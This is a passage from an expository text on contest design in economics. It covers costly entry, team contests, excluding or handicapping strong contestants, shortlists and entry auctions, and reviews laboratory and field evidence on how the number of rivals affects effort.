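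Costly entry also weakens the case for rewarding effort precisely. With two firms certain to take part and linear costs, the all-pay auction produced twice as much effort as the lottery. With an entry cost of 60, the gap narrows to 16.0 against 14.2, because the lottery leaves entrants more of the prize and so attracts more of them. If cost equals effort squared, the prize is 1 and the entry cost is 0.6, the lottery produces more total effort than the all-pay auction, 0.36 against 0.34. A contest with an exponent of 2 produces more than either, at 0.39. Fu and colleagues derive an upper limit from the formula for total cost, which shows that no rule could produce more in a symmetric equilibrium.

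That limit also applies if the organiser announces how many have entered, so an organiser who can already reach it by adjusting the rules gains nothing from the announcement. Fu and colleagues find that the best exponent in a contest with costly entry can be either higher or lower than it would be with free entry. They contrast this with studies of auctions, in which costly entry always lowers the best reserve price.

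### Contests between teams

Boosey and colleagues mainly study contests between groups, such as research teams competing for a grant. Each member privately knows how much they value winning and decides whether to join. The team with the highest individual effort wins and all its members benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to someone else.

Consider two teams of two, with values evenly spread from 0 to 100 and no entry cost. The sum of the two teams' best efforts depends on what members know:

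| What members know | Two individuals | Two teams of two |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own value | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| All values within their own team | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| All values in both teams | 27.8 | 46.7 |

If teammates know each other's values and coordinate on the member with the higher value, that member can make all of the team's effort without duplicating the other's or waiting for it. The contest then becomes an all-pay auction between the two teams' leaders, and expected total effort is 53.3, the average of the lower of the two leaders' values. Boosey and colleagues prove that disclosing values within teams always raises expected total effort and doesn't change who enters.

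Disclosure across teams also solves the problem of who should work, and when entry is costly it can attract more entrants. But the weaker leader sometimes gives up, as in contests between individuals, so total effort can be higher or lower than under secrecy. It is higher if the teams are large enough and high values are common enough, because the two leaders' values are then usually close.

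## Organisers who choose the contestants

An organiser who knows something about the contestants can choose who competes, instead of leaving it to chance or an entry cost. Suppose the city is offering a licence for an ice-cream kiosk, which is worth $10,000 to one firm and $4,000 to each of two others. Everyone knows these values. The city decides which firms may compete, and the firm that spends the most wins.

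### Two unequal firms

In the contest between the firms with values v₁ = 10 and v₂ = 4, the weaker firm never spends more than 4. The stronger firm can therefore always win by spending just over 4, which leaves it a payoff just under v₁ − v₂ = 6. In equilibrium, its expected payoff is exactly 6 and the weaker firm's is zero.

As with equal values, both firms randomise. Write G₁(x) and G₂(x) for the probabilities that the stronger and the weaker firm spend no more than x. Every amount between 0 and v₂ must pay each firm equally well, so

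v₁·G₂(x) − x = v₁ − v₂ and v₂·G₁(x) − x = 0.

The stronger firm is therefore equally likely to spend anything from 0 to v₂, and averages v₂/2. The weaker firm spends nothing with probability (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ and otherwise behaves like the stronger one, so it averages v₂/v₁ times as much. Total effort is

(v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁),

which is 2.8 for values of 10 and 4.

### Excluding the strongest

If the city admits all three firms, the contest has many equilibria. Baye and colleagues' 1996 paper on known values shows that total effort across these equilibria is highest, again at 2.8, when only one of the two weaker firms is active. It is lowest, at about 2.7, when the two weaker firms behave alike. If the city instead excludes the strongest firm, the other two compete on equal terms and together spend 4 on average.

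Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) discovered this exclusion principle in *Rigging the lobbying process*. They had in mind politicians, who keep unsuccessful lobbyists' contributions because refunds would make it obvious that they were selling favours. A politician who wants as much money as possible may do best to exclude the lobbyists who value the favour most.

Total effort equals the licence's average value to the winner minus the firms' combined gain, and exclusion lowers both:

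| Values of the firms admitted | Winner's average value | Firms' combined gain | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 and 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 and 3 | 3.625 | 1.0 | 2.625 |

The last row applies if the third firm's value is 3 instead of 4. With all three firms admitted, the third spends nothing and the total is still 2.8. Excluding the strongest firm would therefore lower the total to 2.625. Excluding it raises the total only if the third firm's value is above about 3.14.

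The increase in total spending from excluding the strongest firm also depends on the highest spender always winning. In a lottery, firms that value the prize at 10, 4 and 4 would spend 3.3 in total, while the two weaker firms alone would spend 2. A strong rival discourages the others less in a lottery because they always have some chance of winning.

### A handicap instead of exclusion

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, object that a politician need not give the prize to the highest spender. She could promise it to the strongest firm if that firm spends almost 10, and otherwise give it to one of the others at random. The strongest firm would then spend nearly all that the prize is worth to it. But the same firm would always win and no other firm would pay, which would look like a bribe.

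Gale and Stegeman therefore propose a handicap. The strongest firm wins only if it outspends every rival by a fixed lead. Otherwise, the highest-spending rival wins. For any lead below v₁ − v₂, the strongest firm adds the lead to what it would have spent without the handicap, and every firm's chance of winning stays the same. With values of 10 and 4, a lead just under 6 raises total effort from 2.8 to almost 8.8. The prize is worth 8.8 to the winner on average, so the firms keep almost nothing.

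Under the best handicap, excluding the strongest firm never increases total effort, though excluding a middling one may. With values of 10, 4 and 3, the city gets the most effort by admitting only the firms with values of 10 and 3. The strongest firm then wins more often, and total effort approaches 8.95.

The exclusion principle applies to organisers who can choose the contestants but not the rule for winning. Gale and Stegeman add that when values are private and some buyers are likely to value the prize more than others, the seller may want to handicap some buyers but not exclude them.

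### Unequal firms with private values

Suppose that the strong firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 9 and 11, that each weak firm's is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 5, and that only the firm knows its exact value. Two weak firms competing against each other then spend 3.67 in total on average, which equals the average of the lower of their two values. Ding's solution for two bidders of unequal strength gives the total when the strong firm competes against a weak one.

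The method pairs each type of one firm with the type of the other that spends the same amount. If a weak firm spends slightly more, it overtakes a share of the strong firm's types, and its gain is that share times its own value. The same holds for the strong firm, and each gain must equal the extra spending. The share of a firm's types that is overtaken, divided by the value of that firm's paired type, is therefore the same for both firms. The two highest types spend the same amount, so they form the first pair, and this condition then determines all the others.

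In this example, a weak firm with a value of 4.09 is paired with the strong firm's lowest type, and a weak firm with a lower value spends nothing. Total effort is 3.20, so the city would still gain by replacing the strong firm with a second weak one, and the exclusion principle holds despite a little private information.

If a weak firm's value for the licence runs from 0 to 50, two such firms spend 16.7 in total. By Ding's formula, total spending is 21.7 if one of them instead faces a rival whose value runs from 0 to 100, and about 25 if the rival is many times stronger. The city gains less by making the contest even when private values are widely spread, because two equal firms then keep half of what the licence is worth to the winner.

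Ding also proves that the firm with the higher value is certain to win only if both firms' values come from the same distribution. When the distributions differ, the all-pay auction therefore has a different allocation rule from a second-price auction.

As Gale and Stegeman's remark suggests, the city could do even better than exclusion. In the example with values near 10 and near 4, the strong firm's marginal value is at least 7 and a weak firm's is at most 5. The city could promise the strong firm the licence if it spends 9, which every type of that firm would accept.

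### Admitting the best two of three

Excluding the weakest contestants has a different effect. In the café licence example, three firms have private values spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose the city can rank the firms from their applications and admits the best two. Each finalist learns that it was admitted, but not whether it ranked first or second. Organisers of real contests also screen applicants. According to Sun and colleagues, the Chinese robotics contest RoboMaster selects teams by their members' résumés, and the start-up programme Y Combinator interviews about 7 per cent of its applicants.

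Write values as fractions of 100 again. A firm of type v is the best of the three with probability v² and second with probability 2v(1 − v), so it gets in with probability 2v − v². Once in, it wins with probability

v²/(2v − v²) = v/(2 − v).

If it spends as much as a slightly higher type v + d, its chance of winning rises by 2d/(2 − v). In equilibrium, effort must therefore rise with type at the rate 2v/(2 − v), which gives

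e(v) = −2v − 4·ln(1 − v/2).

No finalist gains by copying a much higher or lower type either, so this is an equilibrium. In thousands of dollars:

| | All three admitted | Two admitted at random | Best two admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort if admitted, value 30 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Effort if admitted, value 60 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Effort if admitted, value 90 | 48.6 | 40.5 | 59.1 |
| Winner's average value | 75.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
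| Firms' combined gain | 25.0 | 33.3 | 12.9 |
| Total effort | 50.0 | 33.3 | 62.1 |

Excluding the weakest firm raises total effort from 50 to 62, even though that firm would never have won. In both cases the firm with the highest value wins and a firm with value 0 gets nothing, so the totals would be equal if the payment identity still held when the number of firms changes.

### Why the totals differ

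The identity depends on a firm being able to copy everything about a lower type, including how often that type pays. Here it can copy only the lower type's spending. A firm with value 50 is admitted to the contest 75 per cent of the time and then spends 15.1, so it pays 11.3 on average. A firm with value 60 that copies this spending wins just as often, 25 per cent of the time, but the city can see that it is stronger and admits it 84 per cent of the time, so it pays 12.7 on average. This makes copying less attractive than in an open contest, so the city can leave high types with less profit.

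Although the three firms' values are independent, the two finalists' values are related, because both must exceed the excluded firm's. A finalist with value 30 expects its rival's value to be 57 on average, while one with value 90 expects 66. The revenue equivalence theorem requires independent values, so its conditions do not hold in the final.

In the final alone, changing the length of the shortlist changes the number of players and so the allocation rule, which is why Sun and colleagues say that revenue equivalence doesn't apply. But across all the candidates, a single-prize contest gives the prize to the best one however long the shortlist is, provided that stronger finalists spend more. The allocation rule is then unchanged, and total effort differs because the city uses information that the firms can't fake.

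If the city had to learn the ranking from a preliminary contest, a weak firm could disguise its strength by working as hard in the first round as a strong one, and a strong firm could do so by copying a weak one in both rounds. The payment identity would then apply to the two rounds together, and a firm with value 60 would have an expected total effort of 14.4. But its expected effort in the final alone would be 84 per cent of 22.7, or 19.0, so its effort in the first round would have to be negative. Hence there is no equilibrium in which all firms follow the same plan and stronger ones work harder in both rounds. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion for two-stage contests of this kind in general.

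### Two papers with opposite advice

In Sun and colleagues' model of one-stage shortlists, however, every contestant works hardest when the organiser admits everyone, whatever the prizes, abilities or costs. This is the reverse of what the table shows. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that with a single prize, finalists work hardest when there are only two.

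The two papers share almost all their assumptions. In both, abilities are private and independent, the organiser sees the ranking, and finalists learn only that they have been admitted. The papers differ in what a finalist concludes from this.

Counting cases shows that Liu and colleagues' conclusion is right. In 100 contests among three firms, a firm with value 60 is on average the best in 36, second in 48 and excluded in 16, so it should expect to win 36 of the 84 contests it enters, or 43 per cent. Liu and colleagues' formula gives this figure, while Sun and colleagues' gives 31 per cent.

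Sun and colleagues assume that a firm learns nothing about the others from its own admission. But a firm with a value of 60 can face a stronger rival in the final only if the excluded firm's value is below 60, which happens only 60 per cent of the time. Their formula leaves this out, so it gives too much weight to strong rivals. Finalists who believed it would be too pessimistic, and total effort in the example would be 40 instead of 62. The discouragement they find comes from this error.

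Liu and colleagues get the contestants' beliefs right, but their formula for effort does not always describe an equilibrium. They confirm it by checking that effort is never negative and rises with ability, but a finalist might still prefer to do nothing. Suppose the city admits the best two of four firms. Under the formula, a finalist with value 60 would spend 24.9, but it wins only a third of the time, so its expected winnings are 20. Total effort would average 87.6, more than the licence's average value to the winner, which is 80. With ten candidates, total effort would average 195 under the formula.

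The problem is that the finalists' values become too closely related, as in Weber's example of an all-pay auction. Liu and colleagues' most striking results depend on the formula in just these cases. They find that total effort grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates when there are two finalists, and in proportion to that number when the organiser chooses the best shortlist and divides the budget equally among all finalists but the last. Neither result can hold in equilibrium when abilities have an upper limit. Contestants can always do nothing, so on average they never spend more than the prizes are worth to them, and that amount is bounded.

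The case for a shortlist therefore depends on excluding fewer candidates. With four candidates and evenly spread values, the formula does give an equilibrium if the city excludes only the weakest, and total effort rises from 60 to about 64. It is still an open question how much a city could gain by choosing a very short list from a large field.

### Auctioning places in a research tournament

Organisers often can't rank the candidates. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, consider selling the places instead. In their model, firms compete for a prize by doing research, and the best invention wins. Each unit of research is like another draw from the same distribution of inventions, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the research done. The tournament is therefore a lottery, and the cost of a unit of research differs between firms.

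For a fixed prize P and m active firms, total research is

P(m − 1)/(c₁ + … + cₘ),

where the c's are the firms' unit costs. If all firms have the same cost, the total rises with their number, as in any lottery of this kind. But Fullerton and McAfee's organiser wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible, and can charge for entry.

Suppose the organiser wants one unit of research, which costs any firm $1 million, and each firm must also spend $100,000 to take part at all. The organiser sets the prize high enough to get the research, and an entry fee that takes away the firms' expected profit. In millions of dollars:

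| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize needed | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Entry fee per firm | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Organiser's net cost | 1.20 | 1.30 | 2.00 |

With more firms, the organiser can offer a smaller prize, but it loses more in entry fees than it saves on the prize, and with ten firms it has to pay them to enter. Its net cost is the cost of the research plus every entrant's fixed cost, so two firms are cheapest.

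Differences in ability strengthen this result. Suppose there are no fixed costs, and a unit of research costs the three best firms 1, 1.2 and 1.4 million. The organiser pays 1.29 million net with two firms and 1.53 million with three, because the third firm does its share of the research at a higher cost and the entry fee can't exceed what the weakest entrant expects to earn. Fullerton and McAfee prove that two is the best number of entrants whenever the ratio of the weakest entrant's cost to the entrants' average cost doesn't fall as their number grows.

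When a contest has only two places, it matters a great deal who gets them. An obvious method is to sell them to the two highest bidders at the third-highest bid. Each firm then bids what a place would be worth to it if it only just got in, in which case the other entrant would have a lower cost. Suppose costs are evenly spread upwards from zero. A firm's expected profit depends only on the ratio of its cost to its rival's, and for a firm that only just gets in, that ratio has the same distribution whatever its own cost is. All firms therefore bid the same amount, about 11 per cent of the prize before fixed costs, so the organiser can't use the bids to pick out the low-cost firms.

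If costs instead run from 1 to 2, the lowest-cost firm bids 25 per cent of the prize and the highest-cost firm 18 per cent, so the auction picks the right firms. Fullerton and McAfee show that, in general, bids fall as cost rises if c·h(c)/H(c) is decreasing, where H(c) is the share of firms with costs below c and h(c) is its density. This condition holds when costs run from 1 to 2. If the ratio is constant or increasing, the auction fails to pick the right firms.

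The entry auction also fails if firms differ in what they have already invented and do no further research. A firm that only just gets in faces rivals with better inventions and is sure to lose, so it should bid nothing. Every firm, including the best one, reasons this way, so the bids do not identify the best firms. Fullerton and McAfee propose another auction, which they describe as equally simple. It picks the best contestants whether they differ in costs or in what they have already invented.

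## What people do when the number of rivals changes

Economists test these predictions by paying volunteers to compete for small prizes. Some experiments change the payment rule and keep the participants the same, which is the case the revenue equivalence theorem covers, while others keep the rule and change the number of participants. In both kinds, people usually spend more than the theory predicts, so comparing totals is often more informative than looking at the size of any one total.

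### The same bidders under two payment rules

*A Comparison of Multiple-Unit All-Pay and Winner-Pay Auctions Under Incomplete Information* (Barut, Kovenock and Noussair, 2002) reports 23 sessions in which bidders with independent private values competed for several identical units. All-pay and winner-pay auctions raised the same revenue, as the revenue equivalence theorem predicts, but both raised more than the risk-neutral equilibrium predicts. The theorem can't fully explain the equal revenue, because it assumes that both auctions allocate the units in the same way, and the winner-pay auction seemed more likely to give them to the bidders who valued them most.

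In a 1999 version of the paper, Barut and colleagues describe nine sessions with six bidders each. Some all-pay auctions offered two units and others four, and theory predicts the same revenue from both. If values are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and each bidder can win one of k units, the expected total is k(6 − k)/7, which is 8/7 for both two and four units. In the laboratory, the two-unit auctions raised more.

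Noussair and Silver (2006), in *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, had six bidders compete for a single prize. Theory again predicts that all-pay and winner-pay auctions raise the same total, which would be 5/7 of the highest possible value if values were evenly spread. The all-pay auction raised significantly more than both the equilibrium amount and a winner-pay auction. The winner-pay figures came from a similar earlier study, so differences between the studies may explain part of the gap between the auctions. Bids moved closer to equilibrium as bidders gained experience. According to *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents*, only bidders with high values tend to bid too much in such auctions.

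The number of losers may explain why these results differ. In an all-pay auction, the seller collects everyone's excess spending, rather than only the winners' as in a winner-pay auction. With six bidders and four units, only two bidders lose, so the seller collects from nearly the same people in both formats. With one prize, five bidders lose, and the seller collects from them only in the all-pay auction.

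In winner-pay auctions, people bid more when they face more rivals, as theory predicts. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013) found this in *Varying the number of bidders in the first-price sealed-bid auction*. In all-pay contests, theory predicts that most contestants will spend less when rivals are added, but experiments show much less evidence of that response.

### Four, eight and twelve bidders in an all-pay auction

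Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, recruited 120 economics undergraduates and divided them into groups of four, eight or twelve, with five groups of each size. Each group stayed together for ten rounds. In every round, the highest bidder won 100 points, everyone paid their bid, and an assistant read out all the bids for the experimenters to write on a blackboard. The prize was worth the same to everyone, so the total should average 100 points whatever the size of the group. Their published bids give these averages:

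| | 4 bidders | 8 bidders | 12 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Observed total, round 1 | 254 | 427 | 493 |
| Observed total, round 10 | 212 | 266 | 236 |
| Observed total, average of rounds 6 to 10 | 182 | 263 | 248 |
| Predicted number of bids above 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Observed number of bids above 5, round 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Predicted average of these bids | 39 | 35 | 34 |
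| Observed average of these bids, round 10 | 66 | 66 | 59 |

In Gneezy and Smorodinsky's experiment, the groups bid more in total than the prize was worth in 141 of the 150 rounds, and 102 of the 120 students lost money. At first, larger groups spent much more. By the last round, the differences in total spending were no longer statistically significant, and Gneezy and Smorodinsky conclude that revenue no longer depended on the number of bidders.

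That conclusion is more convincing for eight and twelve bidders than for four. Over the last five rounds, four of the five four-bidder groups spent less on average than every eight-bidder group. One four-bidder group spent only 11.5 points in its third round. People who meet repeatedly in a small group may learn to limit their spending together.

Theory predicts that the total bid stays constant as the group grows, because the number of serious bidders hardly changes. In the symmetric equilibrium, two or three people bid more than 5 points whatever the group's size, and most people in a large group bid almost nothing. By the last round the students behaved similarly, except that slightly more of them bid seriously and their bids were nearly twice as high as predicted.

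In Gneezy and Smorodinsky's experiment, fewer students bid close to zero than in equilibrium at every group size. The observed shares of bids below 5 were 20, 50 and 66 per cent for the three group sizes. Their equilibrium formula, which is the same as the one derived earlier for firms with equal known values, gives 37, 65 and 76 per cent. Gneezy and Smorodinsky report that such bids were about as common as in equilibrium, but they put the equilibrium probabilities at 20, 50 and 63 per cent, which does not match their formula.

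### Two, four and nine players in a lottery

In a lottery contest, total effort should rise with the number of players, but each player should spend less. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013) tested this in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, using groups of two, four and nine at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, every player received 1,200 tokens and could spend any number of them on tickets for a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10. A computer randomly regrouped the players each round, but each player's group size stayed the same.

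People spent an average of 331 tokens each in groups of two, 300 in groups of four and 326 in groups of nine. The predicted amounts were 250, 188 and 99 tokens. Individual spending did not differ significantly between group sizes, so total spending rose almost in proportion to the number of players. Groups of nine together spent nearly three times the value of the prize.

Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021), in *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, compared groups of two and three over 25 rounds with 180 students at the University of East Anglia. Some students faced the same rivals throughout, while others faced new ones each round. The table gives totals from both experiments as a percentage of the prize:

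| | Predicted total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues: 2 players | 50 | 66 |
| Lim and colleagues: 4 players | 75 | 120 |
| Lim and colleagues: 9 players | 89 | 293 |
| Baik and colleagues: 2 players, same rival | 50 | 60 |
| Baik and colleagues: 3 players, same rivals | 67 | 99 |
| Baik and colleagues: 2 players, new rivals | 50 | 65 |
| Baik and colleagues: 3 players, new rivals | 67 | 94 |

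In theory, adding a third player to a two-player contest should raise total effort by a third. The observed increase was 66 per cent when players kept the same rivals and 44 per cent when their rivals changed. It was larger with fixed rivals because pairs who met repeatedly spent the least. Baik and colleagues attribute their low spending to tacit collusion. A player with one rival can match that rival's high or low bids, but when there are two rivals, a high bid aimed at one also hurts the other.

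Lim and colleagues cite a 2003 lottery experiment by Lisa Anderson and Sarah Stafford in which people generally spent less when they had more opponents, rather than spending the same amount. Each participant chose how much to spend in each of six situations, with various numbers of players. Lim and colleagues suggest that this drew attention to the number of opponents, whereas participants in their own experiment never had to think about any group size but their own.

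### Why people spend too much

Economists have explained this excess spending by errors, the pleasure of winning and a taste for risk. Each explanation can account for a total that is too high at one group size, but the way the excess changes with the number of players is harder to explain.

If people enjoy winning, a prize of V is worth V + w to them, where w is the value of winning itself. In the lottery, each player should then spend (n − 1)/n² times (V + w). To match average spending in Lim and colleagues' experiment, w would have to be about 320 tokens in groups of two, 600 in groups of four and 2,300 in groups of nine. Beating eight people may be more satisfying than beating one, but it's hard to believe it is worth $20 more when the prize is $10.

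A constant pleasure of winning, w, fits the totals in the last round of the all-pay auction better. Total spending there should equal V + w, so w would be between 112 and 166 points. But the prize and the pleasure together would then be worth more than 200 points, so bids should often exceed 100, and the winning bid did so in only 8 of the 150 rounds.

Gneezy and Smorodinsky calculated how much their students would have to like risk to bid as they did. The students would have to prefer an even chance of 50 or 100 points to any guaranteed amount below about 92 points, or below about 98 in groups of twelve. Gneezy and Smorodinsky rejected this as implausible. Baik and colleagues measured attitudes to risk separately from the contest by having students choose between gambles. Those who chose riskier gambles did not bid significantly more in the contest.

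Random errors explain the lottery results best. Someone who chose at random between 0 and 1,200 tokens would spend 600 on average, however many rivals there were. The predicted amount is below 600 at every group size and falls as groups grow, so random errors raise average spending most in large groups.

By a rough calculation, average spending in pairs would match the data if 23 per cent of players chose at random and the rest spent the predicted amount. The same share of random choices in groups of nine would give a total of about 1.9 times the prize, which is more than double the prediction but well below the observed 2.9.

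Lim and colleagues fit more careful models, in which people choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, but not always. In quantal response equilibrium, everyone correctly anticipates how others behave, including their mistakes. In a cognitive hierarchy, each person thinks everyone else reasons less deeply. Both models fit each group size well, but only if choices are noisier in groups of nine than in pairs, and the data clearly reject the same amount of noise in both.

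The way people changed their spending supports this. When players in pairs changed their spending between rounds, they moved 65 per cent of the time towards the amount that would have earned them most in the previous round. The figure was 58 per cent in groups of four and 49 per cent in groups of nine, which is no better than chance. Given what their rivals spent, players in groups of nine would have earned most by spending nothing.

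This explanation fits the all-pay auction only at first. A model with large errors predicts that total spending rises with the number of bidders, as it did in the first round, but it doesn't explain why totals later became so similar across group sizes. Gneezy and Smorodinsky suggest that bidders in large groups lose more from their mistakes and so learn faster. In their groups of twelve, the share of bids of 5 points or less rose from about 35 per cent in the first round to 70 per cent in the fifth.

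It isn't clear why people in large groups learned quickly in the all-pay auction but not in the lottery. The students in the auction saw every bid and faced the same rivals each time, while lottery players saw only their rivals' combined spending. Luck may also have made mistakes harder to notice in the lottery, because a player who spends too much can still win. Lim and colleagues found that players who had just won were less likely to change their spending.

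### Programmers with randomly assigned rivals

Researchers observed spending directly in these experiments, but in field studies they usually observe only performance. In the programming contests that Boudreau and colleagues studied, participants had 75 minutes to solve three problems on the online platform TopCoder. The platform awarded points for correct solutions and deducted some for slow ones. It randomly assigned contestants to "rooms", usually of 16 to 20 people, and paid prizes to the top two in each room.

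The 2013 version of the study covers 774 rooms and 2,796 contestants between 2005 and 2007, slightly more than the later version cited above. The number of rivals varied for reasons unrelated to a contestant's skill, because registrations rarely divided evenly into rooms and some people dropped out. Boudreau and colleagues compared scores in rooms of 17 with scores in rooms of 19 at each skill level.

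Extra rivals had no measurable effect on the least skilled contestants. Contestants of intermediate skill scored lower with more rivals, and the fall was largest some way below the top of the skill range. Only the most skilled scored higher. Fewer than 5 per cent of the observations came from skill levels at which scores rose with more rivals.

This is close to what theory predicts for contests of this size. With evenly spread private values and linear costs, the crossing point was 3/4 when a third contestant joined two others. Between 17 and 19 contestants, the same formula for effort gives

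v² = (16 × 19)/(17 × 18),

so v is about 0.997 and only the top 0.3 per cent of types should try harder. That is for a single prize. With two equal prizes, the crossing point is about 0.977 and the top 2.3 per cent should try harder. TopCoder's second prize was smaller than its first, which puts the prediction between these figures. The exact share depends on how skill is distributed, but a positive response confined to a few per cent is what one should expect.

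Boudreau and colleagues also fitted a version of the all-pay model to their data, allowing for convex costs and the actual distribution of skill. Its predictions fell within the margin of error of their more flexible estimates across 93 per cent of the range of skill. In a simulation with 24 contestants instead of 19, the best contestants gained up to 189 points and those of moderate ability lost up to 110.

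Total effort can rise even when the average score falls. In the uniform example with a single prize, going from 17 contestants to 19 lowers average effort by 9 per cent but raises total effort by 1 per cent. An organiser who wants most participants to stay interested may therefore prefer small rooms, even if larger ones would produce slightly more total effort. TopCoder uses these contests partly to keep its members engaged, and it caps rooms at 20.

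### What a score reveals about effort

The model assumes that contestants choose their scores, at a cost that depends on ability. But a programmer can also score badly because of a mistake or a risky approach that failed. In *Field Evidence on Individual Behavior & Performance in Rank-Order Tournaments*, Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these causes using records of more than 4,000 programmers on the same platform, including how long each spent on a problem and whether the solution contained logical errors.

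Average scores again fell as the number of rivals rose, and fell much more for each extra "superstar", a rival of outstanding ability. Scores fell most among skilled programmers just below the top. When they had more rivals, these programmers made more errors of logic, but they did not visibly work less or take more risks. A small group at the very top, excluding the superstars themselves, did better when more superstars were present, and some evidence suggested that they worked harder.

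The fall in scores just below the top may therefore come from pressure, which can make people think less clearly, rather than from a decision to try less. Time spent on a problem is an imperfect measure of effort, though, because it doesn't show how hard someone concentrates. It is especially ambiguous in these contests, where a faster solution earns more points. The data fit the shape of the theoretical curve well, but they don't establish that changes in effort produce it.

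Contestants were randomly assigned to rooms and learned who was in theirs only when the contest began, so they could not have expected a large room and practised less beforehand. Any response to the number of rivals had to come during the 75-minute contest.

### Whether more rivals weaken motivation

Extra rivals usually make winning less likely, which gives most contestants a reason to try less. Garcia and Tor argue in *The N-Effect* that adding competitors weakens motivation even when the chance of success stays the same. In their view, people compete partly because they compare themselves with others, and these comparisons matter less when there are many competitors.

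Garcia and Tor found that in 2005, American states with more test takers per venue had lower average scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam. The correlation across the 50 states was −0.68, and −0.35 after controlling for factors such as income, parents' education and population density. They found a similar pattern at the University of Michigan, where 1,383 students took a short reasoning test in 22 sessions. The correlation between the number of students in a session and their average score was −0.56.

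Neither result shows that the number of rivals caused the lower scores. Garcia and Tor acknowledge that crowded venues might be more distracting and that stronger students might choose less crowded ones, although they doubt that either explains the SAT result. They note that large venues typically spread students across many classrooms. That also weakens their explanation, since a student in an ordinary classroom may not notice how many others are in the building. SAT takers also compete for university places with people at other venues, so the number at one venue is a poor measure of how many rivals they have. The Michigan students took their test among a series of questionnaires and may not have thought of it as a competition.

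A timed quiz provides better evidence. Garcia and Tor asked 74 students to finish eight easy questions as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. They told some that they were competing against 10 people and others that they were competing against 100. In both cases, the fastest 20 per cent would win $5. Students who thought they had 10 rivals took 28.95 seconds on average, and those who thought they had 100 took 33.15 seconds. The difference was only just statistically significant (F = 4.09, p < 0.05).

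Incentives can change with the size of a contest even when the share of winners stays fixed. In Fang and colleagues' model, scaling up a contest between equally able people lowers effort when costs are convex, even if nobody cares how they compare with others. If abilities differ, a larger pool discourages weak contestants and encourages strong ones, as when the city merged its two licence contests. With evenly spread values and linear costs, average effort would rise slightly, from 0.145 in a pool of 10 to 0.158 in a pool of 100. A slower average time in a larger pool is therefore compatible with ordinary incentives, but they don't always lead to one.

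To address comparison more directly, Garcia and Tor asked 47 students in another study to imagine a five-kilometre race in which the first 10 per cent of finishers would each win $1,000. The students rated how much faster than normal they would run on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.43 with 50 runners and 4.89 with 500. The difference was significant among students who tended to compare themselves with others, but not among the rest. This supports Garcia and Tor's explanation, but it relies on what people say they would do, and each student answered for both race sizes.

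The two lottery experiments are evidence against a strong general loss of motivation. People in groups of nine spent about as much as people in pairs, even though each player's chance of winning was lower and weaker motivation should have reduced spending further. However, buying tickets differs from concentrating on a test, and noisier decisions in large groups could have hidden a small loss of motivation. The programming contests are closer to Garcia and Tor's tests, and average scores fell in them too. But the programmers whose scores fell most made more mistakes and did not visibly reduce their effort.
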